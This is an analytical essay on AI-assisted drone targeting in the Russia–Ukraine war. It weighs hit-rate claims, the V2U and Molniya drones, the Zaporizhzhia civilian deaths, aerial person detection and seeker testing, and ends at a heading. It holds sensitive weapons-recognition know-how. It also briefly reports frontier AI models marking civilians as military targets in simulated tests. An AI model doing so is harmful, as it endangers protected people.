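The most striking figures for terminal guidance suggest that it makes drones several times more likely to hit.

| Reported in | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Agreement among interviewees from the military and companies |
| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Azhnyuk's preliminary results from one brigade |
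| Stanislavova, December 2026 | Not stated | Two to four times higher | The Fourth Law |

CSIS bases its figures on interviews. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but CSIS cites no count of launches and hits. If the interviewees had all heard the same estimate, their agreement would be little extra evidence. CSIS also says the change makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a baseline success rate of 20%, but from a baseline of 10% the improvement would be seven- to eightfold.

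The baseline also depends on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30% to 50%. A rise to 75% would multiply the success rate by 1.5 for a pilot who starts at 50%, and by 7.5 for a beginner who starts at 10%. If the best crews received the modules first, some of the reported gain would come from their skill.

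A hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with guidance modules. Forty crash or lose their link on the way, 20 find nothing to attack, and 40 lock on to a target, of which 32 hit. The unit could report a success rate of 32% per launch or 80% per lock. Comparing the 80% with an older rate of 20% per launch would greatly exaggerate the module's effect. Azhnyuk's figures are for how often drones hit their targets, but it is unclear whether they include drones that never got close enough to lock on.

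Even a careful count of hits would be weak evidence of how well a drone classifies targets. CSIS credits the improvement in hit rate to autonomous navigation, which makes up for jamming and for pilots' lack of skill. In its account, the operator confirms the target before the final approach begins. The drone also counts as accurate if it lands within a "reasonable" radius, so it may hit a tank without hitting a weak point. A module could therefore raise the hit rate from 20% to 80% even if it couldn't distinguish a tank from a bus.

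The figures do not separate learned tracking from simpler methods either. A tracker that compares raw pixels would also keep steering after the link failed, so it might provide much of the same gain. Fibre-optic drones, which trail a long cable instead of using radio, avoid jamming without recognition software. At the CSIS event, the analyst Kateryna Bondar called them a much simpler solution. A unit could measure what the neural network contributes by randomly assigning crews to a pixel tracker or a learned tracker and counting every launch.

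In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. The manufacturer said it worked reasonably well on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but small frontline drones had trouble getting within range and following moving targets. It also said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Two months earlier, CSIS had put the recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre on average and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

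Both accounts could be true of different products and cameras, but the numbers often come from people with a product to sell. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study with the 70–80% figure, told Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. The newest figure, from December 2026, also comes from the module's maker, which claims, according to Stanislavova, that TFL-1 adds about 10% to the price of a drone.

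If that price is right, the module could be worthwhile even at the low end of the company's claim. A unit with a 20% hit rate needs five drones per hit on average. If the module doubles the rate to 40%, the unit needs 2.5 drones, which cost as much as 2.75 ordinary ones. An army might reasonably buy the module on this basis without knowing which part of the software produced the gain.

### When software suggests the target

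Some drones also help the operator find a target. Zala says Lancet's software marks potential targets on the screen. Once the operator confirms one, the drone locks on and follows it. Zala says this shortens reaction time and reduces the crew's workload.

Bondar explained at the CSIS event that a chip on a Ukrainian drone can similarly analyse the video, so the operator sees images that software has already interpreted. Мартищенко's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an enthusiastic claim that the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it while the pilot may not even see it.

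The box moves some of the work of choosing to the software, even though the person still decides whether to attack.

| Software on the drone | What the person does | What the software does | How the wrong object could be hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker only | Finds, classifies and selects the target | Follows it | The person marks the wrong object, or the tracker slips |
| Suggestion boxes and tracker | Confirms a marked object or looks for another | Detects and classifies candidates, then follows the confirmed one | The software marks the wrong object and the person confirms it, or the tracker slips |
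| Automatic selection | Sets the area and types of target | Detects, classifies, selects and follows | The software accepts the wrong object, or the tracker slips |

Suppose a drone's camera passes over five military and 20 civilian vehicles, and the software marks four of the military vehicles and two of the civilian ones. A busy pilot may look only at the six marked vehicles, in which case the software has ruled out the other 19. If the pilot confirmed all six without checking them, one attack in three would be on a civilian vehicle. If the pilot recognised one of the two mistakes, the share would be one in five. The fifth military vehicle might escape because the software didn't draw the pilot's attention to it.

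The weaknesses of learned classifiers therefore matter again, because a background cue or an unfamiliar object can cause the software to draw a box. If the drone has only a tracker, such errors can make it lose its target but do not affect which vehicle the pilot notices first.

The pilot's confirmation is a useful check only if the pilot can see the target well enough to reject it. A vehicle a kilometre away may cover very few pixels, and CSIS notes that many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video. Waiting would give a better view, but a pilot who waits too long may lose the link to jamming before confirming. If the software marks a target at 1 kilometre and jamming starts 300 metres from it, a drone flying at 20 metres per second reaches the jamming in 35 seconds. Software that finds targets from farther away could therefore lead pilots to approve attacks on vehicles they can't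 properly identify.

ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, can detect targets by itself. According to CSIS, the types it can identify include infantry, artillery, tanks, civilian cars and minivans. Being able to identify civilian cars could help the software leave them unmarked, or it could let the software offer them as targets, depending on which types the developers or crew tell it to mark.

It is harder to establish what Lancet classifies. *Интеллектуальное наведение «Ланцета» оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026) describes a Russian Telegram channel's analysis of strike footage in which graphics show the drone recognising and locking on to a target. The channel guessed from the detection range and other indirect signs that the drone first collects several measurements of an object and then classifies it as suitable for attack. The graphics could also come from a simpler system that draws a box around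 anything that stands out.

Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that only suggests targets for an operator to confirm still counts as semi-autonomous. A designer could remove the confirmation step without changing the camera, classifier or tracker. The drone would then select its own target, as Russia's V2U reportedly can.

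## Drones that pick their own target

The V2U is a small winged drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) treats it as the most autonomous weapon Russia has used in Ukraine, though she writes in her summary only that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat.

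The main evidence that V2U drones pick their own targets is that those Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication. Those intercepted in June and July had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have reached them at least some of the time. The later drones have no communication link to jam, but nobody can call off their attacks either.

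The drone carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and cameras. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a successor to the detector that Westlake trained to find warships. Bondar writes that the software recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion rather than by "semantic classification". This is an odd description of YOLOv5, which normally sorts objects into trained classes, one frame at a time. Perhaps a second program detects movement, or the developers trained the network on one broad class. A drone that attacks only trucks has a much narrower target profile than one that attacks anything that moves and stands out from its background.

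Bondar also describes a case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She takes this as evidence that the group selected its own target. But the V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven, and an observer on the ground could not tell whether one had.

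The V2U drone can select its own targets, but it does not do so on every flight. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that on some flights a person picked the target and the software only handled the final approach, like the guidance modules that follow an operator's choice. A report of a V2U strike is therefore not enough to show that software chose the target.

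### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a Russian drone made of foam and plywood. Bondar puts its initial cost at about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet, and cites a count of roughly 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025. The standard Molniya follows an object that its operator has locked on to, without classifying it.

Russia began flying a version of the Molniya drone with more software in May 2026, according to DroneXL. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones first shot some down near Zaporizhzhia in late June. By July 1, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, had described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board that hit a Ukrainian facility.

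On July 6, another Molniya flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The blast killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators on August 24, and Meduza (2026), an exiled Russian news site, summarizes them in detail. The investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where software would pick the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Bondar calls the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

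### How investigators read the wreckage

Investigators combined several findings to assess whether a drone had selected its own target, because no single part of the wreck shows this. Most of those findings have another possible explanation.

| Finding | What it supports | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator | Nobody steered the drone to its target | It was flying to preset coordinates |
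| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | No operator was watching live video | They were all flying to preset coordinates |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin | The drone could analyse what it saw | It used them only to navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could find its way without satellites | None needed, but this concerns the route and not the target |
| Code listing kinds of object to attack | Developers had trained it to recognise targets | The software was on board but not in use |

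A drone could use a Jetson computer to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, although DroneXL argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for one. In a Ukrainian study of autonomous Russian weapons, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out that American Tomahawk missiles navigated this way in the 1980s. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job, and the study associates the more powerful Jetson with detecting and classifying targets. The Jetson therefore suggests that the drone did more than navigate, although a builder might fit a more powerful computer than the job requires.

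The code is the best evidence. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so experts could read which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. The code shows what the developers built the drone to do, but DroneXL goes too far in calling this "proof of what the hardware was doing". To establish what the drone did on July 6, investigators would need a record of its last camera frames with the boxes and scores the software assigned to them, and none of the published accounts mentions one.

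There is also some doubt about which drone the code came from. Meduza says the unencrypted computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider says the Jetson computers were in the wreckage of other drones. Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so their computers would have been easier to read. If the code came from another drone, the conclusion also depends on whether the fatal drone ran the same software. That is likely for drones launched in one wave, but not certain during a series of tests.

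Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters two wrecks, and Nvidia recognised its product in the photographs. The company denies selling the computers in Russia but acknowledges that resellers offer them widely. The photographs do not show the drone that killed the three people, and they cannot confirm what its software contained. Ukrainian officials are the only source for both, and they have good reason to publicise Russian attacks on civilians. Their account may still be true, and its physical details are consistent with one another.

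Many other outlets have reported the story, but they mostly repeat the Times, so they add little independent confirmation. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the claim to the Ukrainian military and its investigators. Some outlets have dropped the Times's caution. By October, for example, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua was reporting as fact that the drone had chosen its own target.

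### What caused the deaths

The people who planned these flights chose to send the drones to petrol stations, where civilians refuel their cars. According to DroneXL, the city's acting mayor counted 54 Russian drone strikes on petrol stations there in the 24 days to July 27. Local air-defence officials said that the tests of autonomous drones concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices.

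The software's reported task was to choose an aim point at the station, but the drone never reached that stage because it could not get around the apartment building. This was a failure of navigation or obstacle avoidance. A drone with a template matcher, or with no recognition software, could have hit the same building.

The deaths are therefore not evidence that a classifier misidentified an object. The software might have classified something on the wall as a propane tank and steered towards it, but no published evidence suggests this. A more accurate classifier would not have stopped the drone from hitting a building in its way. If the drone had reached the station and correctly recognised a propane tank, the explosion might have killed more people.

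It is also debatable whether choosing an aim point amounts to target selection. If the software searched for tanks only at the station the operator had chosen, a person selected the target and the software decided where to hit it. If the software would attack the first tank it detected on the way, it was choosing among objects nobody had looked at.

The difference depends on where the search begins. A drone that searches within 50 metres of a programmed point covers about 0.008 square kilometres. One that starts searching a kilometre earlier, across a strip 400 metres wide, covers 0.4 square kilometres, about 50 times as much. The larger area could contain a neighbour's gas tank or a second petrol station. The recovered computer may well store the setting for where the search begins, but the published accounts do not give it.

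Beskrestnov describes a clearer case of target selection. Gwara Media (2026) quotes him as saying that an operator can show such a drone what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it sees. He also said that V2U drones under AI control attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

### Ukraine's own tests

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the Times in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing similar weapons in Russian-annexed Crimea, using AI to select targets. According to Meduza, no deaths from these attacks had been reported by late August. This is weak evidence that nobody died, because Ukraine does not control the area and could not easily inspect the results.

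Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a 2024 test that reportedly killed people. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says there was no video and no connection to the drones. His company has not repeated the test.

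Nobody saw the attacks through the drones' cameras. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and that the company concluded the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but artillery or other drones could also have killed them. The hit rate is also unknown. Two of the ten drones may each have found a person while the other eight found nothing, or several may have attacked the same soldier while others hit tree stumps.

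This trial also provides little evidence of how well the software classifies targets. If the instructions were to attack everything, the software mainly had to separate objects from the background, and hardly any object it struck would have counted as a mistake. Attacking a truck while sparing the ambulance next to it is a much harder task.

It is unclear whether some other Ukrainian drones select their own targets. According to LB.ua, soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they used Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The software picks out a target from a database, locks on and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone selects the target, or only that it can finish an attack after the link fails. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reports that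 Ukraine is testing drones that find their own target, while soldiers say that people still decide whether to attack.

Beskrestnov told a Ukrainian technology publication in September that Ukraine had started using AI to search for targets before Russia did and had its own prototypes, but that Russia had expanded production very quickly. He is most worried about the Molniya, Russia's cheapest drone, because Russia can put the software on it along the entire front.

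### Larger drones and the end of 2026

Russia may be bringing the same technology to longer-range weapons. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with autonomously guided drones. She adds that some Russian designs can also find and select targets without an operator, but does not establish that the drones used against Kyiv did so.

"Autonomous guidance" can refer to navigation alone. Frontliner's *Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the jet-powered Geran-4 as a drone that detects and strikes targets on its own, but Molfar and AIN list it among the drones that carry Susanin, a camera-based navigation module. The same drone might carry both kinds of software, but a Susanin module found in a wreck would be evidence only of the navigation software.

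Kryzhanivska also reports that Russia has recently sent dozens of jet-powered drones against Ukraine in daylight, although they do better at night. Analysts think the purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems, which is plausible because daylight would suit ordinary cameras. Russia would need some of the drones to send back video, or another aircraft to watch them, because a drone that transmits nothing and explodes at the end of its flight returns no images to learn from.

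Molfar and AIN argue that Russia can tolerate inaccurate software, even with a 25% error rate, because the drones are cheap and numerous. If four drones each have a 75% chance of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, at least one will choose correctly 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.25⁴). But on average one of the four will attack the wrong thing. The attacker may accept wasting a cheap drone, but sending more drones exposes people on the ground to more mistakes. Drones with identical weights may also all make the same mistake, so sending four may help the attacker less than the calculation suggests.

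### What field reports can measure

Field reports can show that a drone flew without an operator, what computer it carried and, if the software is readable, which objects it was trained to attack. It is much harder to tell from them how often the drone's classifier is right.

The best evidence that software chose the aim point would be hits on objects that arrived after launch. If drones without a radio link repeatedly hit tanker lorries that had just pulled in at petrol stations, and not the empty spaces beside them, this would be almost certain. Strikes on the stations themselves would not be enough, because a drone with no classifier would also hit a station some of the time if a person had programmed its coordinates. Hits on propane tanks would be more informative, but a planner can find a fixed tank on a satellite image and program its position too.

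False-alarm rates are even harder to measure, because wreckage shows where a drone came down but not what it flew past without attacking. Suppose investigators confirm that drones of one type attacked three objects by mistake. The false-alarm rate would be 10% if the drones' cameras had passed over 30 objects that were not targets, but 0.1% if they had passed over 3,000. Mistakes in the countryside may also go unreported, since a drone that dives into an empty barn looks much like one that crashed.

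If the network's weights and code can be read from the recovered computers, Ukrainian experts could test the classifier directly on pictures of petrol stations, farm tanks, lorries and people, and count how often it misses a target or accepts the wrong object. They would also need to reproduce the drone's camera and the minimum score it requires for a match, because either could change the results. The published accounts describe no such test. They identify propane tanks as a likely target but don't indicate whether the drone would also accept a farm water tank.

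## Aiming at people and in places with civilians

Some air-defence guns have picked their own targets for more than 40 years. The American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, finds incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without operator input. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) agrees with the ICRC that autonomous attacks will probably spread to more kinds of targets and places, and he attributes this largely to machine learning. If he is right, learned recognition could make weapons more accurate and still change whom they endanger.

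### Why older seekers attacked ships, tanks and radars

An older seeker works best when the target gives off a strong signal and little else nearby does. A warship is a large, warm shape on a cooler sea, and an air-defence radar broadcasts its own signal. A tank is harder to find among trees and buildings, but it is a big metal object with a hot engine. A person is small, reflects little radar energy and is about as warm as other large mammals.

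Even in size alone, the targets differ greatly. The table uses rough dimensions for each target, seen from directly above at 10 centimetres of ground per camera pixel.

| Target | Size from above | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Frigate | 130 × 15 m | 195,000 |
| Tank | 7 × 3.5 m | 2,450 |
| Person lying down | 1.8 × 0.5 m | 90 |
| Person standing | 0.5 × 0.3 m | 15 |

A template of the standing person would contain only 15 numbers, and plenty of bushes and fence posts would match it.

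The same targets are also easier to attack lawfully. The ICRC calls tanks, warships and military radars military objectives "by nature", because their contribution to the enemy's war effort varies little. A civilian truck becomes a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, for example to reach the front. A seeker that looks for such trucks could also attack similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. A better classifier might recognise the truck every time, but whether the truck was a lawful target would still depend on how it was being used.

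### Mines and sentry guns

Anti-personnel mines already attack people using only a pressure plate. The ICRC notes that armed forces have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons. The harm caused by anti-personnel mines led many states to ban them in a 1997 treaty.

South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, which Samsung developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea, used cameras and heat sensors to detect people. Accounts differ on whether it could fire without an operator's approval. It had less need to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because hardly anyone was allowed in the strip of land it watched. Software used in a village would have to make that distinction.

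Mines and sentry guns can target people without a neural network, but a mine stays in place until someone steps on it, and a sentry gun covers one piece of ground. Learned recognition may let a moving weapon search for people in a cluttered place, if detectors can find them from the air.

### How well detectors find people from the air

Much of the evidence comes from search and rescue. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) measures an object's size as the square root of the area of the box around it. In TinyPersons, a dataset for testing detectors on very small figures, most people measure between 2 and 32 pixels. By this measure, the person lying down in the table above would be 9.5 pixels.

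Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a small modern detector, YOLO11n, on video of a person walking along a trail. They counted a success if the walker was in one of the 16 most likely places in the frame. The detector could process either the whole frame at reduced size or each of 24 full-resolution tiles.

| Camera height | Frame shrunk to 640 pixels wide | Frame shrunk to 1,280 pixels wide | 24 tiles |
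|---|---|---|---|
| 117.5 m | 1.8% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 60.3 m | 23.1% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| 9.3 m | 69.2% | 17.3% | 3.8% |

The original frames were 3,840 pixels wide, so shrinking them to 640 reduces a person 18 pixels long to 3 pixels. Splitting them into tiles keeps the detail, but this did worst near the ground, where the walker looked much larger. A drone diving at 30 metres per second would go from 117 metres to 9 metres in 3.6 seconds, and its software would have to change settings on the way.

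These figures overstate how well a weapon would perform. A rescuer can check all 16 places, but a drone that attacks only the likeliest one will miss a person who is sixteenth on the list. The walker also wore red on bright gravel, which made detection easier.

When a person in earth-toned clothes stayed still, the best YOLO11n setting ranked the person's location among its top 16 in at most 7.5% of samples. The person lay in the open, sat against a tree or was half hidden under branches, viewed from heights of 60 to 117 metres. With a bright vest, the rate rose to up to 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, but was a third or less at 117 metres. Height, pose, clothing and cover varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and some groups had as few as five samples.

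Soldiers wear dull colours to avoid being seen, while rescue workers and many journalists wear bright ones to be noticed. A drone with such a detector could therefore be better at finding the people it should spare than the people it was sent to attack. It could also overlook a wounded person lying beside its target.

Heat sensors do better in some conditions. YOLO11n found 54.5% of people in thermal images from recordings outside its training set, with about one false alarm for every seven images. Venkat and Anjali also describe a rescue drone, built by David Schedl, Indrajit Kurmi and Oliver Bimber, that combined thermal images taken along its flight path to see past leaves. It found 38 of 42 people hidden under forest canopy and raised one false alert. But it flew at about 1 metre per second and relied on people keeping still and being warmer than their surroundings. A reconnaissance drone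 might be able to use this method, but a diving attack drone could not.

Detectors can also miscount people in crowds. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports a precision of 0.574 and a recall of 0.410 for a compact detector. For every 100 people in view, it would find 41 and draw about 71 boxes, about 30 of them wrong. The paper nevertheless describes its detections as highly reliable. In a crowded square, the detector sometimes drew several boxes around one person, which may account for some of the errors. A weapon that used these boxes to estimate how many bystanders were near a target could badly overcount or undercount them.

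A detector that scores well on a benchmark may do worse in a new place. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold to allow 0.5 false alarms per image at one mountain location. At new locations it found 45% of people, but with 0.87 false alarms per image. They also report that Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy took a detector that had 84% recall on a rescue benchmark and ran it on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

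Missed detections may matter less to an attacker than to a rescuer, because a rescuer has to find one particular person, while a drone sent to attack soldiers in a trench can attack any of them. Low recall therefore does not rule out such a weapon, but frequent false alarms would mean that drones are wasted on rocks.

Reports from Ukraine mostly concern tracking people a pilot has already found. Following a soldier into a wood is easier than finding one there. The Kyiv Independent reports that The Fourth Law's neural networks help a drone stay locked on to soldiers hiding in tree cover, but it gives no separate success rate for soldiers under trees.

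### Appearance and legal status

Detecting a person does not establish that attacking them is lawful. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians unless they are directly taking part in the fighting. It also forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. A civilian does not lose protection merely by carrying a rifle. The ICRC points out that a person's status can change within seconds.

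People with different legal status can look the same from above. The second and third rows below are based on the ICRC's own examples.

| What the camera shows | Person whom the law allows soldiers to attack | Person whom the law protects |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier lying still | One waiting in ambush | One who is unconscious |
| A soldier moving a rifle and raising both arms | One preparing to fire | One laying down the rifle to surrender |
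| A civilian carrying weapons out of a military base | One taking them to the other side's forces | A thief acting for personal gain |
| Someone in civilian clothes near the front | A soldier scouting | A resident |

The information in an image limits how accurate any classifier can be. Suppose each of 100 images shows a soldier lying still, with nothing to indicate why. Seventy of the soldiers are waiting in ambush and 30 are unconscious. A classifier that labels every image "ambush" is right 70% of the time, and no classifier can expect to do better from those images. A weapon that acted on those labels would attack all 30 unconscious soldiers. More training data would not help, though longer video or another sensor might.

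A human operator who sees only the same image faces the same limit, but may be able to wait, ask another unit what it has seen, or call off the attack. A drone without a radio link can do little of this once it has begun its dive.

Even the labels for training images would be open to dispute. According to the ICRC, some states, including Belgium and France, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, regard it as a sign of a wish to negotiate. Networks trained by different armies might therefore learn to classify the same picture differently.

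Fighters may also disguise themselves. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Russian troops have operated in civilian clothes and vehicles, and quotes a Ukrainian drone pilot who said Russian troops had attacked his brigade's positions in Ukrainian uniforms. It also quotes the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, who wrote that Russia often uses scouts in civilian clothes in towns, some of them unarmed. A classifier that relied on uniforms or visible weapons would miss the unarmed scouts, and one that learned to treat people in civilian clothes as targets would endanger the town's civilians.

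### Attempts to recognise protected people

Some researchers believe software could recognise at least some protected people. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that autonomous weapons identify surrendering, wounded and unarmed people from visible-light or infrared images. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes recognising protected symbols and basic signs of surrender as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its example is a standard object detector that marks the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital.

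A red cross is relatively easy to recognise because it has a fixed shape that developers can photograph from many angles, though a painted cross may not show up at all on a heat sensor. Surrender is harder because it can take many forms. One successful picture is also not enough to establish an error rate. There appears to be no public measurement of how often a drone's software recognises a soldier who is surrendering or wounded.

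Kateryna Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on Ukrainian footage can tell a tank from a person, but that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". Most of the footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, which may not record the details that would help.

General-purpose AI models have also made this kind of mistake, marking civilians as targets in simulated drone images, according to Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) notes that the test did not assess real-world targeting accuracy.

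Developers may not be trying to solve even the easy cases, such as recognising protected emblems. An article in Just Security argues that red crosses and United Nations markings appear to be missing from military training sets, or that the models treat them as background. Tests then do not check whether a model recognises them. The article adds that aid workers often travel in organised convoys, which can resemble military ones. If the training images show only convoys of army trucks, the convoy could become a spurious feature.

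### Whether better recognition would spare civilians

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also warns that drone swarms unable to recognise defenceless soldiers could leave no survivors, which may violate the ban on denying quarter. The ICRC supports these legal arguments with examples rather than measured error rates, but the argument from ambiguous gestures does not depend on how well today's networks perform.

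By contrast, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, suggests that deep learning could reduce both misidentification and unintended harm to civilians. It notes that some systems analyse people's behaviour specifically to limit such harm. A reduction is plausible where the harm would come from a recognition error, such as mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

Recognition would help less with errors about what people are doing. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike near Kabul's airport killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because US forces believed a white Toyota Corolla was carrying a bomb. A classifier that correctly identified the car would not have corrected that belief. The strike also shows that human control does not prevent such mistakes, so a fair test of an autonomous weapon would compare it with real operators instead of perfect ones.

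The argument that target recognition spares civilians is stronger if recognition can only stop an attack. Suppose a designer adds a camera to a weapon that would otherwise strike anyone in an area, and the camera cancels 60% of the attacks on protected people. If nothing else changes, 40% of those attacks remain. But if commanders come to trust the weapon and use it 2.5 times as often in similar places, the number of attacks on protected people returns to its original level (0.4 × 2.5 = 1).

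An enemy could also exploit this safeguard by travelling in civilian vehicles or misusing the red cross emblem. The army using the weapon would then have a reason to switch the safeguard off.

The effect on civilians also depends on what the weapon replaces. A drone that recognises soldiers might kill fewer civilians than shelling a whole village would, but more than an operator who watches each target before attacking would.

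### Whether armed forces will use the weapons there

Militaries may choose not to use a weapon among houses and trees even if it can work there. Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine is very unlikely to let its long-range drones choose their own targets soon, because they spend so long over Russian cities. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* adds that current defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target.

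Practice has not always been so cautious. In Ukraine's 2024 test, the order was reportedly to destroy everything. Such an order could be lawful only if the commander had good reason to believe no civilians were in the area. The location would then be the main safeguard, as it was for the sentry gun.

Russia has reportedly tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia, where one killed three civilians. The tests suggest that an attacker willing to accept civilian deaths may use such drones before their target recognition is good.

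Better recognition could encourage armies to use these weapons in towns. An older heat seeker would waste many of its attacks on parked cars and warm roofs, so even an army indifferent to civilians might not use it there. If a learned classifier makes fewer of these mistakes, such an army has less reason to keep the weapon out of towns.

Jamming also pushes armed forces toward drones that choose their own targets, because these need no radio link. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Ukraine's reported tests give both predictions some support.

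At least one new drone has search limits similar to those of older weapons. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a NATO-backed Swedish drone relied on a map drawn by a person when it picked and bombed its own target. Such a map could confine a drone to a stretch of trench and keep it out of the next village, but it would not protect a family that entered the permitted area after launch.

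The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, and says commanders must assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target continues until somebody or something has identified the particular person or object. If a drone has no radio link, no operator can make that identification after launch, so any later check would depend on the drone's own software.

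## Testing a seeker before it is fielded

Once a drone without a radio link takes off, nobody can correct its choice of target, so the armed force that launches it has to rely on earlier tests. Engineers have tested conventional seekers for decades, and most of their methods also work on a seeker with a learned classifier. The two kinds of seeker differ in how much testers can infer about situations they did not test.

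### From a written requirement to a live firing

A hypothetical missile for attacking armoured vehicles might be required to accept any object at least 5 metres long and at least 10 degrees warmer than the ground, and to accept no more than one civilian car in 100. Engineers divide these requirements into smaller ones for the sensor, processor and software, and write a test for each. To check the heat limit, for instance, they can point the seeker at a heated plate and raise the plate's temperature from 9 to 11 degrees above the background.

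In later tests, engineers run the software on recorded and simulated images of whole scenes. They then mount the real seeker on a table that tilts and turns as a missile would, while a projector shows it a moving infrared scene. The seeker's steering commands go into a flight simulation, which changes the scene in response. Testers can run thousands of simulated attacks this way without using up a missile.

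The results depend on how accurate the simulated scenes are. Gray lists several difficulties, including inaccurate computer models of vehicles, uncertain material properties, and targets that nobody can obtain for comparison. A learned classifier is especially vulnerable to such errors if the same software generates its training and test images. If that software makes every tank's exhaust too bright, the classifier may learn to rely on bright exhausts, and the laboratory test will not reveal the mistake.

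Engineers test a seeker outdoors by mounting it on a tower overlooking real vehicles, or by flying it towards them on an aircraft without releasing it. A flight of this kind, called a captive flight, can record dozens of passes, and the seeker can fly again the next day. The Doolittle Institute's *Autonomous Target Recognition* lists tower and flight tests among the research interests of the US Air Force's munitions laboratory.

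Live firings come last and test the seeker together with the motor, fuze and warhead. Each one destroys a missile, so there are usually few. In the Brimstone trials of 2005, 21 of 22 missiles hit. Even if those firings were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. Live firings are therefore too few to measure rare recognition errors.

### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

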